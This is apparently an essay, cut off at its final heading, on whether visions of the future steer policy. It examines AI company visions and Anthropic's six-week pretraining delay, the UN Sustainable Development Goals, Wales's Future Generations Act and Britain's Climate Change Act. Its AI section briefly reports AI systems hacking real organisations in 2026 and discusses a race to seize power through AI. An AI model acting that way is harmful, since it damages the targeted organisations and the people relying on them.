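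There could also be a race for powerful AI before the abundance arrives, because whoever gets it first may be able to take everything, and nobody could then force them to share. Amodei's entente offers rivals a share of the benefits, but only once the coalition has military superiority and would no longer need to keep its promise, so a rival might reasonably prefer to race. The American and Soviet governments had a similar problem in 1946. The defensive technology d/acc favours would make losing the race less dangerous, if it was ready in time.

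### Visions as claims to power

Some scholars study how a picture of the future can shape policy whether or not it comes true. In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginaries*, which Jasanoff later defined as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". The 2009 paper compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Americans tended to see the atom as a dangerous force that a responsible government had to contain, while South Korea's leaders saw it as a way to develop the nation. The two governments regulated and promoted nuclear power accordingly.

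One executive's essay could become part of an imaginary if governments started to plan around it, and there are signs that they have. The White House now has an Accord on Super Intelligence, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the accord recommends letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. However, AI systems broke into several real organisations in 2026, which gave officials reason to act regardless of what company leaders had written.

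Critics think these visions mainly serve the companies. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, argues that the promise of AGI helps companies justify their growing power and deflect regulation. For example, objecting to a data centre can look petty if people believe AGI will solve climate change. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that promises of salvation and warnings of doom are both hype, because they exaggerate what the technology can do and distract from the harm it does now.

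The charge that AI's capabilities are exaggerated has become much less credible. AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, which few people expected in 2022. But the argument about power gets stronger as AI improves, because whoever controls the systems then controls more.

OpenAI's blueprint met the same suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported in April that many readers were asking how far to trust the company's motives, and that some critics saw the ideas as a cover for avoiding regulation. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* accepts that the company is probably acting in its own interest, but argues that the blueprint should be taken seriously because public institutions have produced nothing as comprehensive.

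In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid being accused of propaganda. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explains that he wrote the earlier essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for". His motives are hard to judge from outside. Outsiders can more easily look for decisions in which a company gave something up, and ask whether the vision played any part in them.

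### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model. He adds that no incident had prompted the delay.

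The stated reason was therefore risk. In September, Amodei (2026) had called for a slowdown on the same grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He opened that essay with the diseases AI could cure, but wanted to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, he gave AI's benefits as a reason not to stop altogether, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build it first and his belief that companies can build it safely. If the hopeful vision affected the decision, it probably shortened the delay. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it.

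Someone who only wanted to avoid a disaster would have had the same reason to wait as Amodei. He might reply that the vision and the risks belong together, since he wrote in 2024 that the risks were all that stood in the way of a good future. He also said that year that many of the benefits seemed inevitable because markets would deliver them, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. On that view, it makes sense that his decisions are mostly about risk.

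The six-week delay probably gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

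Anthropic's second commitment was to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this rule lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These figures all depend on one model of how AI research speeds itself up, but they suggest that the 14-day rule matters more than the first commitment, even though it got less attention.

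Even if the six-week delay didn't change when dangerous capabilities arrived, it could have been worthwhile if Anthropic used the time to make its weights much harder to steal. It may also have weakened the company's competitive position. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The best evidence of a real delay is that Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false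 statement carries legal risk. Investors didn't seem worried. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

OpenAI's record looks similar. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were worried about safety. According to Fortune (2026), both companies had also paused training by early September, after AI systems repeatedly hacked real organisations. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI down, and some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Concern about risks explains all of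 these decisions better than any picture of a good future does.

OpenAI's blueprint, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), has had smaller effects. By June it had drawn more than 400 responses, and the company was choosing who would receive research grants. The grants are a real use of money, but they didn't require OpenAI to change its products or give up any of its profits.

Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training when it published the draft. The company plans to revise the code and use the new version to guide development from 2027. Outsiders could then give Microsoft's models a task that can be finished only by breaking one of the code's rules, and see whether the models stop.

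## The Sustainable Development Goals

In September 2015, the members of the United Nations agreed, without a vote, on what the world should be like by 2030. The UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015) describes a world free of poverty, hunger, disease and want. It sets 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty, achieving gender equality and protecting the oceans, and 169 more specific targets, most of them due by 2030. The goals are a good test of whether a broad shared vision can steer governments, because nearly every government accepted them and researchers have had more than ten years to look for effects.

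### How governments agreed on so much

The goals replaced the Millennium Development Goals, eight aims, mostly for poor countries, that expired in 2015. At a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, Colombia proposed a new set that would also cover the use of the Earth's resources. A working group led by Hungary and Kenya drafted the list, and thousands of people from civil society took part in the consultations. Many of the goals resemble the individual features that did well in Karnofsky's survey, such as "no one goes hungry", which are easy to agree with.

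The details were harder to agree on. The United Nations' *Setting Stage for Upcoming Session, General Assembly Transmits Text* summarises what delegates said shortly before the final summit. South Africa's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, called the text "not a perfect document" but a political balance. Twelve countries complained that negotiators had changed two targets on genetic resources at the last moment. African states said that the target on reproductive health must not lead to a right to abortion. Venezuela refused to let anyone monitor its energy policies, and the United States said that nothing in the text created new legal obligations. Governments could agree on so much partly because each could decide how to interpret the text in its own country.

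The text of the Sustainable Development Goals describes the targets as "aspirational and global" and leaves each government to set its own national targets and decide how to fit them into its plans. Governments meet every year at the High-level Political Forum, where they can present voluntary reviews of their progress. There is no penalty for a bad review or for never writing one. A government can bind itself by passing a law, as Wales did in 2015 with its own well-being goals, but the UN does not require this. *Global Governance by Goal-Setting* (Biermann, Kanie and Kim, 2017) describes this approach as a new way of governing, in which non-binding goals and weak institutions leave states a great deal of freedom.

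### One exact target and one vague one

Target 3.1 is to reduce the world's maternal mortality ratio to less than 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. In 2026 the ratio was still nearly three times the target, with about four years left. Anyone with the figures can check whether the world has met the target, but even this target doesn't specify who has to do what. Because it is a global average, the world could meet it if a country with 20 deaths per 100,000 live births did nothing more and a small country with 500 made no progress.

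Target 12.8 is to ensure that by 2030 "people everywhere have the relevant information and awareness for sustainable development" and for living in harmony with nature. It includes no number and doesn't specify which information is relevant or how much awareness is enough, so a government could report progress whether it had printed a leaflet or rewritten its school curriculum.

Many targets fall between these two. Target 16.5, for example, is to "substantially reduce" corruption and bribery, which gives a direction but no amount.

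To track progress toward the goals, statisticians from governments and UN agencies drew up a list that now has more than 230 indicators. At first, nearly 40% had no internationally agreed method of measurement. The London committee of 1787 could judge its success by watching the ports, but the UN adopted many of its aims before agreeing on how to measure them.

### Speeches, laws and budgets

The largest study of the goals' political effects came out in 2022, after 61 scholars had reviewed more than 3,000 studies. Biermann, Hickmann and colleagues, in *The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force?*, summarise the results. The reviewers looked mainly for three kinds of effect:

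- *Discursive* effects are changes in what people say. A minister might quote the target on road deaths in a speech.
- *Normative* effects are changes in laws and policies. The government might lower speed limits because of the target.
- *Institutional* effects are changes in organisations. The government might set up a road safety agency.

They would call the goals transformative only if all three kinds of effect appeared throughout a political system.

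The reviewers found that the goals were widely discussed. By then, 176 countries had presented reviews at the forum, and cities, companies and charities were using the language of the goals. Some governments had also made institutional changes. The Netherlands set up bodies to coordinate work on the goals, and Germany encouraged its ministries to consult each other about them. But new laws were rare, and there was hardly any evidence that governments had moved money to pursue the goals, except in some cities and regions. The finding about budgets is probably the most telling, because funding the goals, unlike mentioning them in a speech, means taking money from something else.

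Governments also tended to choose the goals they already favoured. Paraguay adopted its national development plan for 2030 in 2014, a year before the UN adopted the goals, and never merged the two. Both rich and poor countries continued to put economic and social goals ahead of environmental ones. Four years after the summit, South Africa adopted an energy plan under which coal would still supply 59% of the country's electricity in 2030. With 17 goals to choose from, a government can defend almost any decision, for example by citing the goal on infrastructure to build a motorway or the goal on climate change to cancel it.

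The review had difficulty establishing cause. Many of the underlying studies credited the goals with any policy change after 2015 that matched them, but some of these reforms had been under discussion for years. Governments had long debated how to reorganise the UN's development work, for instance, and later used the goals to justify changes they might have made anyway. This assumption would overstate the goals' effect, yet the reviewers still found little.

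Other weaknesses of the review could have hidden real effects. It relied mostly on journal articles in English and had little evidence from the poorest countries or from local government, where some of the more promising changes were happening. It also covered only research published up to April 2021, a little over five years after the goals took effect.

Later research by Biermann's group came to much the same conclusion. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?*, published on the European Commission's research website, reports on the group's project up to the end of 2024 and finds "only limited steering effects so far". The researchers analysed documents from more than 159 international organisations and found that many used the goals to justify work they were already doing.

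Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), who had all worked on the 2022 review, give a more positive assessment in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*. Introducing seven new studies, they write that the goals have begun to take root in social, political and administrative systems, though much more in some places than in others. This goes beyond talk, but a ministry can make a goal part of its routine without changing how much it spends. They also describe a backlash against the goals in the United States and Argentina.

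### Progress by 2026

The UN has enough data to judge trends for 139 of the 169 targets. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) sorts them as follows:

| Progress since 2015 | Share of the 139 targets |
|---|---|
| On track or already met | 15% |
| Moderate, but needs to speed up | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

The UN reports that 36% of these targets are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are advancing too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 level. The 36% figure somewhat overstates progress, because it includes targets whose moderate progress is still too slow to meet them on time. Only about 21 targets are on track, and 30 of the 169 can't yet be assessed. A separate count in the *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) also puts fewer than a fifth of targets on track.

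The UN announced its figures in a press release headed *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026). The improvements it lists are real. Nearly a billion people have gained safely managed drinking water since 2015, and deaths from AIDS fell by 35% between 2015 and 2024. But in the headline, the UN credits the goals with all the listed improvements that followed their adoption. These include the rise in internet access from 40% to 74% of the world's population, and phone companies would probably have expanded access without the goals.

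### Whether the goals made the difference

To know what a goal achieved, we need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose that in a country 40 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 2015, and that this rate had been falling by 4% a year. If it keeps falling at that pace, it will be about 22 per 1,000 in 2030. The country will have met the UN's target of 25, but the goal will have made no difference.

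In another country, suppose the rate was 100 in 2015 and heading for 60 by 2030. Because of the goal, the government opens more clinics, and the rate falls to 40 instead. The country misses the target by a long way, but the goal has saved the lives of 20 children in every 1,000.

One test of the goals' effect is whether progress sped up after 2015. Brookings (2024), a think tank in Washington, found that it did on only three indicators: new HIV infections, access to HIV drugs, and access to electricity. Eight others improved or worsened at about the same pace as before, and progress on nine slowed. Most countries (132) were on track to meet the child mortality target, but there is little sign that the goal helped them. Among low- and middle-income countries, progress had slowed significantly in 42 and sped up significantly in only 20.

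Ordonez-Ponce (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on Sustainability Trends*, used a simpler test that compared 2000–2015 with 2016–2022. Of 16 goals, six improved significantly, eight did not change significantly and two got worse. This comparison is less informative, because anything that rises steadily from 2000 to 2022 will be higher in the second period even if nothing changed in 2015. The study also used only one measure per goal. Hunger was among the six that improved, although the UN reports that food insecurity is well above its 2015 level. Ordonez-Ponce calls the work exploratory and doesn't claim to measure the goals' direct effect.

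A slowdown doesn't prove that the goals failed. The pandemic, wars and rising debt all set countries back, and progress might have slowed even more without the goals. Some targets were also very unlikely to be met from the start, and missing them reflects their difficulty more than a government's lack of effort. For example, the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, forecast that 44 countries with more than a million people would miss the target on secondary education.

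The Millennium Development Goals did better on pace. Brookings estimates that faster progress during their 15 years saved at least 21 million more lives than earlier trends would have. To estimate how many of these were children, Brookings extended each country's trend from 1990 to 2000 and, separately, its trend from 1996 to 2001. Even in hindsight, the estimates ranged from 9.7 million to 18.7 million.

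Even a clear change of pace does not show what caused it. HIV drugs became much cheaper in the same years, for example, and that might have happened without any goals. If the Millennium goals did help, one reason may be that there were only eight, so governments and donors had fewer to choose from.

### The case for the goals

Defenders of the goals can point to benefits that don't depend on meeting the targets. SDG Action's *Governance through goals* argues that long-term goals can bring more immediate advantages, such as a common language. A health ministry, a charity and a development bank can all refer to target 3.1 and know that they mean the same thing, which makes it easier to work together and compare results. This benefit is modest, and it is the one for which the 2022 review found the most evidence.

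The evidence that the goals improved data is stronger. Between 2016 and 2026, the UN's database grew from 115 indicators to 233, and from about 330,000 records to 3.2 million. Every indicator now has an agreed method. Countries would have collected some of these figures anyway, particularly on health, but without the targets statisticians would have had much less reason to agree on how to measure so many other things. Better data is therefore probably the clearest effect of the goals.

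Fewer than a third of the indicators for gender equality, cities, climate and peace have enough data to show a trend. Official development aid also fell by 23% in 2025, and statistical offices in poorer countries were already reporting cuts to their surveys. Even where good data exist, such as on deaths in childbirth, they save lives only if somebody acts on them.

Civil society groups can press governments to act. The 2022 review found that groups in several countries, including some in Africa, had begun to use the goals to hold governments to their promises. If a health minister cuts spending on midwives, campaigners can publish the latest maternal death rate and point out that the government accepted target 3.1. They would find it much harder to hold a government to target 12.8. Campaigners also need a government that will listen. One study in the review reported that Paraguay's government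 worked on the goals mostly with agricultural companies and gave civil society groups no meaningful way to take part.

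## The Well-being of Future Generations Act in Wales

Campaigners might find it easier to hold a government to its goals if the law required it to pursue them. Wales tried this with the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which became law in April 2015, five months before the UN adopted the Sustainable Development Goals. The UN's goals mostly changed how people talked about sustainable development, so the question for Wales is whether a legal duty also changed public bodies' decisions.

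### Goals, objectives and a Commissioner

The Act sets seven goals. Wales should become more prosperous, more resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. According to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), 55 public bodies now have to pursue these goals. They include the Welsh Government, councils, health boards and the National Library. Each body writes its own well-being objectives, explains how they will contribute to the goals, and must act to meet those objectives. The Welsh Government has to publish its objectives within six months of each election.

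The Act also lists five "ways of working": thinking long-term, preventing problems, integrating different aims, collaborating, and involving the people affected. For example, a council that wants to close a swimming pool should ask whether the town will need one in twenty years and whether people will become less healthy without it. It should also consider how the closure would affect the health board's objectives, whether a school could share the pool, and what the swimmers think. The council can still close the pool after considering these questions.

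None of the seven goals includes a number. Ministers have to choose national indicators, currently 50, and set milestones for what they should show by certain dates. But public bodies don't have to use the indicators to monitor their own progress, so a council can write its own objectives and decide how to measure them. Britain's Climate Change Act is much stricter, with numerical limits and an independent adviser.

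A Future Generations Commissioner, whom ministers appoint for seven years, promotes the Act and advises public bodies. The Commissioner's strongest power, under section 20, is to review how a body is applying the Act and make recommendations. According to Minnis, bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow these recommendations. However, Derek Walker, Commissioner since 2023, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that public bodies have to cooperate with a section 20 review and respond to its recommendations, but don't have to carry them out. He was giving evidence for *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the committee's review of the Act's first ten years.

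### The M4 relief road

The best-known decision that people link to the Act is the rejection of a new motorway. The Welsh Government had planned 23 km of six-lane road south of Newport, at a cost of £1.4 billion, to relieve congestion on the M4 around the city. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape with protected wildlife sites. A public inquiry sat for 83 days in 2017 and 2018. The inspector recommended building the road, but Mark Drakeford, the new first minister, rejected the plan on 4 June 2019.

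Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, welcomed the refusal as a "brave decision" and said she had warned that the road was a short-term solution that didn't support the Act's ambitions (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

Drakeford explained the decision differently. His letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (2019), gives two separate reasons. First, the Cabinet had concluded in April that it could not accept the cost of the road given the other demands on its budget, and Drakeford saw no case for forcing people to sell their land for a road that was not going to be built. Second, he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Gwent Levels.

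Drakeford mentions the Act itself only near the end of the letter, in a list of legal duties, where he says that refusing the road would not breach it. Earlier, he includes the government's well-being objectives, which the Act had required it to set, among the many things he considered. He doesn't give the Act or the objectives as a reason for refusing.

The environmental economist Calvin Jones has wondered whether Drakeford left the Act out of the letter on purpose, because a refusal based on it might have been open to a legal challenge (Haines, 2025, *Future generations law ‘lacks teeth and funding’*). This is plausible, since ministers write such letters knowing that opponents may take them to court. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the Act had no influence.

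The events before the letter are better evidence. The Act was already in force during the inquiry, when the Welsh Government under Carwyn Jones, the previous first minister, was still arguing for the road. What changed afterwards was the government's leader and its view of its finances. On the day of the decision, BBC Wales political editor Felicity Evans wrote that Drakeford had always been less keen on the road than Jones (BBC News, 2019).

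The seven goals did not clearly favour refusal either. Protecting the Gwent Levels fits the goal of a resilient Wales, which the Act defines largely in terms of healthy ecosystems. But the government's own assessment found that the road would probably bring moderate benefits to lone parents and deprived communities, and that doing almost nothing would harm them. Someone who gave most weight to the goal of a more equal Wales could have cited the Act in favour of building the road.

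The Act may still have helped the road's opponents by giving them an official ally, and it may have encouraged Drakeford to value the wetlands as highly as he did. But he had enough reason to refuse the road without the Act, so it probably explains only a small part of the decision.

Jones gives the Act more credit for the default 20mph speed limit, telling the Senedd committee that it would be hard to imagine Drakeford's government pressing ahead with the limit without the Act. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) also says the Act helped bring about "ambitious transport policies". Both are informed opinions, but the second comes from the office whose job is to promote the Act, and neither shows what ministers would have done without it.

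### The closure of Cymer Afan school

Three months before the M4 decision, the High Court considered whether people could use the Act to challenge a public body. Neath Port Talbot council wanted to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive, a school in the Upper Afan Valley. Parents argued that losing it would damage the community, contrary to the Act's goal of cohesive communities. They asked for permission to bring a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully, but the court refused permission.

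BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* quotes Mrs Justice Lambert as saying that the Act only sets a target duty that is "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". Such a duty sets a goal for a public body to pursue for the population as a whole, but doesn't give any individual a right to a particular result. She concluded that judicial review was not the right way to enforce the duty.

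11KBW (2019), the chambers of the council's barristers, gives a different account. It says that at the hearing on 12 March the court assumed, in the claimant's favour, that she could use the Act in this way, but refused permission because the council had complied with it. This account deserves some weight, because the council's lawyers would have had good reason to report the broader ruling if they had won it that day. The hearing was for a renewed application, so a judge had already refused permission once, and the words the BBC quotes may come from that earlier refusal.

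The council had complied on either account. According to the BBC, the judge found the closure "not inconsistent" with the council's published well-being objectives. The council had written those objectives itself, and the more broadly a body words its objectives, the harder it is to show that it has broken them.

The decision did not settle the law permanently. Howe chose not to intervene, partly because the case was at too early a stage to set a precedent. Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, told the Senedd committee that some of the Act's duties could be suitable for judicial review, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working. In her view, residents might win against a council that closed a school without considering the long-term effects, but probably not against one that considered them first. However, Walker wrote in 2025 that, as he understood it, none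 of the very few attempts to use the Act in judicial review had received permission to proceed.

The Act has sometimes worked better outside the courts. Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, used it to appeal successfully against a short-term licence. But the campaign group Food Sense Wales told the committee about failed attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

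### The Senedd committee's review

The committee, which had members from four parties, took evidence from May to December 2025. It received 59 written submissions, held five days of hearings, and ran discussions with nearly 350 citizens. In March 2026 it reported that the Act had been radical and ambitious, but that public bodies had been too slow to put it into practice and the results had been mixed.

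Few of the citizens had heard of the Act, but they liked its aims once somebody explained them. They said the best measure of its success was whether officials listened to citizens. Some praised Swansea Council and a volunteer network in Torfaen, but regarded these as exceptions. More often, they felt that consultations were tokenistic and that officials ignored their views.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports much greater awareness, saying that over 80% of stakeholders in a recent survey had a good understanding of the Act. But stakeholders are much more likely than the general public to have dealt with the Act at work.

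The Auditor General, whose office also checks how public bodies apply the Act, found that it was changing conversations, influencing longer-term plans and affecting some day-to-day decisions. He also found that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and said the health system needed to make more progress. He concluded that the Act was not producing the intended system-wide change. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals, and his assessment is persuasive because his job is to promote them.

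The government's approach to prevention shows how little the Act controls budgets. Walker recommended that the Welsh Government reserve money for prevention and increase the amount over time. The government refused, arguing that this would leave councils and other bodies less free to manage their own budgets. That is a reasonable concern, but without protected money a health board can easily keep postponing prevention to treat people who are already ill.

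Public bodies have mostly done the planning and reporting that the Act requires, but the Welsh Local Government Association said people often ignore the results. Each area has a Public Services Board, where the council, health board, fire service and environment agency plan together. The Vale of Glamorgan council complained that preparing an assessment and a plan takes up nearly half of each board's five-year cycle. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which bodies use the language of the Act while working against its aims.

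Most of the committee's evidence is testimony, much of it from organisations that have to follow the Act or campaign about it. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was difficult to prove that any decision had resulted from the Act. After ten years, the Welsh Government had only sketched out how it might evaluate the law. Researchers could start by comparing the decisions of the eight bodies that came under the Act in 2024, before and after that date, with those of similar bodies that had been covered all along. Eight is a small sample, but this would be better evidence than asking the bodies whether they think they have changed.

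### Courts or encouragement

The committee's liveliest argument was about enforcement, and its witnesses were fairly evenly split. Rhodri Williams, the barrister for the Cymer Afan campaigners, had called the Act "virtually useless" because individuals could not rely on it. Mick Antoniw, a former minister who sat on the committee, thought the Act was vague and had lacked a proper means of enforcement from the beginning. The Welsh Local Government Association said the Act had no obvious way to test whether a decision advanced its goals, and no consequences if it did not.

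Howe, the Auditor General and Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the law's original proponents, all preferred to encourage a change of culture. They think officials who see the point of long-term thinking will apply it to decisions no court would examine. If the main risk is a lawsuit, officials may concentrate on proving they followed procedure. Jones described the same problem with naming and shaming, which he considered a Commissioner's only serious threat. He said that once a Commissioner gets a reputation as an auditor, public bodies start playing games and ticking boxes.

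But many bodies already tick boxes under the present weak enforcement, though stronger enforcement could make the problem worse. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, told the committee that putting the Act into practice is often little more than box-ticking.

Supporters of encouragement can also point to Israel, where a Future Generations Commissioner had the power to delay legislation. The post was abolished after a single term. This is only one case, but it suggests that antagonizing the politicians who can abolish the post is a bigger danger of having a strong Commissioner than extra paperwork.

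As a middle course, the committee asked the next government to consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals. This would help people who can't afford to go to court, but it might not have saved Cymer Afan. If 11KBW's account is right, the court assumed the claimant could sue and still found the council had complied. A Commissioner would face the same problem unless the Senedd also made the duties more precise. In a case like the M4, a judge would have to decide whether a road that might help deprived communities but damage wetlands was contrary to the goals as a whole, which is a political question.

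Howe's own proposal avoids some of this difficulty. She wanted Commissioners to be able to go to court when a body failed to meet the requirements of a section 20 review. If a review required a health board to publish a plan for preventing diabetes, for instance, a judge could easily check whether the board had published it.

Any new power would also need money. Jones said the Commissioner's office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. He suggested taking 0.1% of the budget of every body under the Act, which would raise about £30 million. Section 20 reviews cost extra, and a change in accounting rules means the office can no longer save up for them. When the committee reported, Commissioners had carried out only two, both under Howe. She said the threat of a review alone had sometimes made a body act, but the Institute of Welsh Affairs found it unclear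 whether the reviews themselves had changed anything. Because ministers fund the office that is supposed to criticise them, the committee wanted the Senedd to take over appointing and funding the Commissioner.

### After the 2026 election

The outgoing Labour government made few changes in response. On 24 March, Hutt (2026), the minister responsible for the Act, said the next government would consider many of Walker's recommendations.

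Plaid Cymru won 43 of the 96 seats in the election on 7 May (Markson, 2026), and its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, formed a minority government, the first not led by Labour. The party had promised to review the Act. In *Focussing on our priorities*, it called the law world-leading but complained that it had too often led to overlapping plans instead of results that improve people's lives.

The new government published its programme for the next four years on 22 September. The announcement, *Programme for Government sets "a new ambition for Wales"* (Welsh Government, 2026), gives priority to NHS waiting lists, the cost of living, jobs, schools and child poverty, and doesn't mention the Act or a review of it. Ap Iorwerth did promise that departments would work together, which is close to what the Act means by integration and collaboration. On 21 September, the government had announced £121 million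 for a new centre to cut waiting times. That should help people who need treatment now, but the committee's chair had said the most urgent change was for health bodies to put prevention first.

The committee wants draft findings from a review by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election. Meanwhile, Walker has begun to use his strongest power, the section 20 review. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* reports that he announced a review of energy policy because Wales is not on course to meet its renewable energy targets. He planned to gather views in July and August and settle on the review's exact focus in October.

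Giving him the power to go to court would require amending the Act, and Plaid Cymru is six seats short of a majority. Labour's position is uncertain. Hutt told the committee she saw no need for stronger enforcement, but the committee that recommended it had a Labour chair.

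## Britain's Climate Change Act

Unlike the Welsh goals, the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets a numerical target. It originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In 2019, Parliament raised the target to 100%, or net zero, which lets Britain emit some gases as long as it removes the same amount from the air, for example by planting trees. Few of the politicians who voted for either target will be in office in 2050, so the Act also sets limits that apply much sooner.

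### From 2050 to a five-year limit

These limits, known as carbon budgets, each cap the country's total emissions over five years, so lower emissions in other years can make up for a cold winter. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, the government must set each budget by 30 June of the twelfth year before it starts, so the deadline for 2038–2042 was 30 June 2026. MPs may find it easier to approve a strict limit when their constituents won't be affected by it for over a decade.

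The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a level for each carbon budget. Ministers can choose a different level but must publish their reasons. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget, and ministers must then publish policies that they think will meet it. Every June the Committee reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must reply by 15 October. If the country exceeds a budget, ministers must explain why and propose ways to make up for the excess later.

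Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan (2018), in *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, compare the Climate Change Committee's role to the way many countries set interest rates. In both cases, experts who can take a longer view have a formal role because politicians are tempted to put off unpopular decisions. Unlike a central bank's committee, which sets the rate itself, the Climate Change Committee can only advise.

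Simple arithmetic gives a figure close to Britain's emissions budget for 2028–2032, although the Committee used detailed models of the economy. In 1990, Britain emitted about 800 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. An 80% cut would leave 160 million tonnes in 2050. Emissions in 2016 were 466 million tonnes, and a straight line from there to 160 passes through 340 in 2030. Five years at that level make 1,700 million tonnes, compared with 1,725 million in the actual budget.

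Parliament has now set seven budgets:

| Period | Average cut from 1990 | Year set | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 25% | 2009 | Met |
| 2013–2017 | 31% | 2009 | Met |
| 2018–2022 | 37% | 2009 | Met |
| 2023–2027 | 51% | 2011 | On track |
| 2028–2032 | 57% | 2016 | Credible policies in place |
| 2033–2037 | 78% | 2021 | Plans for about three-fifths of the cuts are credible or carry only some risks |
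| 2038–2042 | 87% | 2026 | Plan due after Parliament's approval |

The assessments come from the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), which also notes that Parliament set the two budgets for 2023–2032 when the goal was still an 80% cut, so Britain has to keep emissions well below them to be on course for net zero. Setting budgets 12 years ahead gives everyone notice, but it also means that a change in the goal takes years to affect them. The Act lets ministers amend a budget if circumstances have changed significantly, but they have not tightened these two.

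### Coal and offshore wind

A budget covers the whole economy and leaves the choice of technology to ministers and companies. For electricity, the Committee recommended cutting emissions from more than 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2008 to less than 100 by 2030. A coal power station emits roughly 900 grams and a gas one roughly 400. Under that limit, coal could supply at most 11% of the country's electricity, or gas at most 25%, even if every other source emitted nothing. In practice, this meant closing the coal stations and getting at least three-quarters of electricity from wind, nuclear, solar and other low-carbon sources.

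Britain uses about 300 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so cutting emissions from 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to 100 saves 120 million tonnes a year. That is about a third of the 345 million tonnes a year that the 2028–2032 budget allows on average for everything, including cars, farms and factories.

According to Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023), the Committee's recommendations played a key role in shaping the Electricity Market Reform of 2013. Under this reform, the government guarantees new wind farms a price. If a wind farm has a contract at £80 per megawatt-hour and the market price is £60, electricity customers pay the £20 difference. If the market price is £100, the wind farm pays £20 back. Investors take less risk, so they can lend more cheaply. This matters for offshore wind because nearly all of the cost comes before the turbines start running.

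Offshore wind supplied less than 1% of Britain's electricity in 2008 and about 17% in 2024. Coal supplied about 40% in 2012, but the last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. The Act did not require this mix. A government that preferred onshore wind or nuclear power could have built more of either instead and stayed within the same carbon budget.

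### Why emissions can be counted

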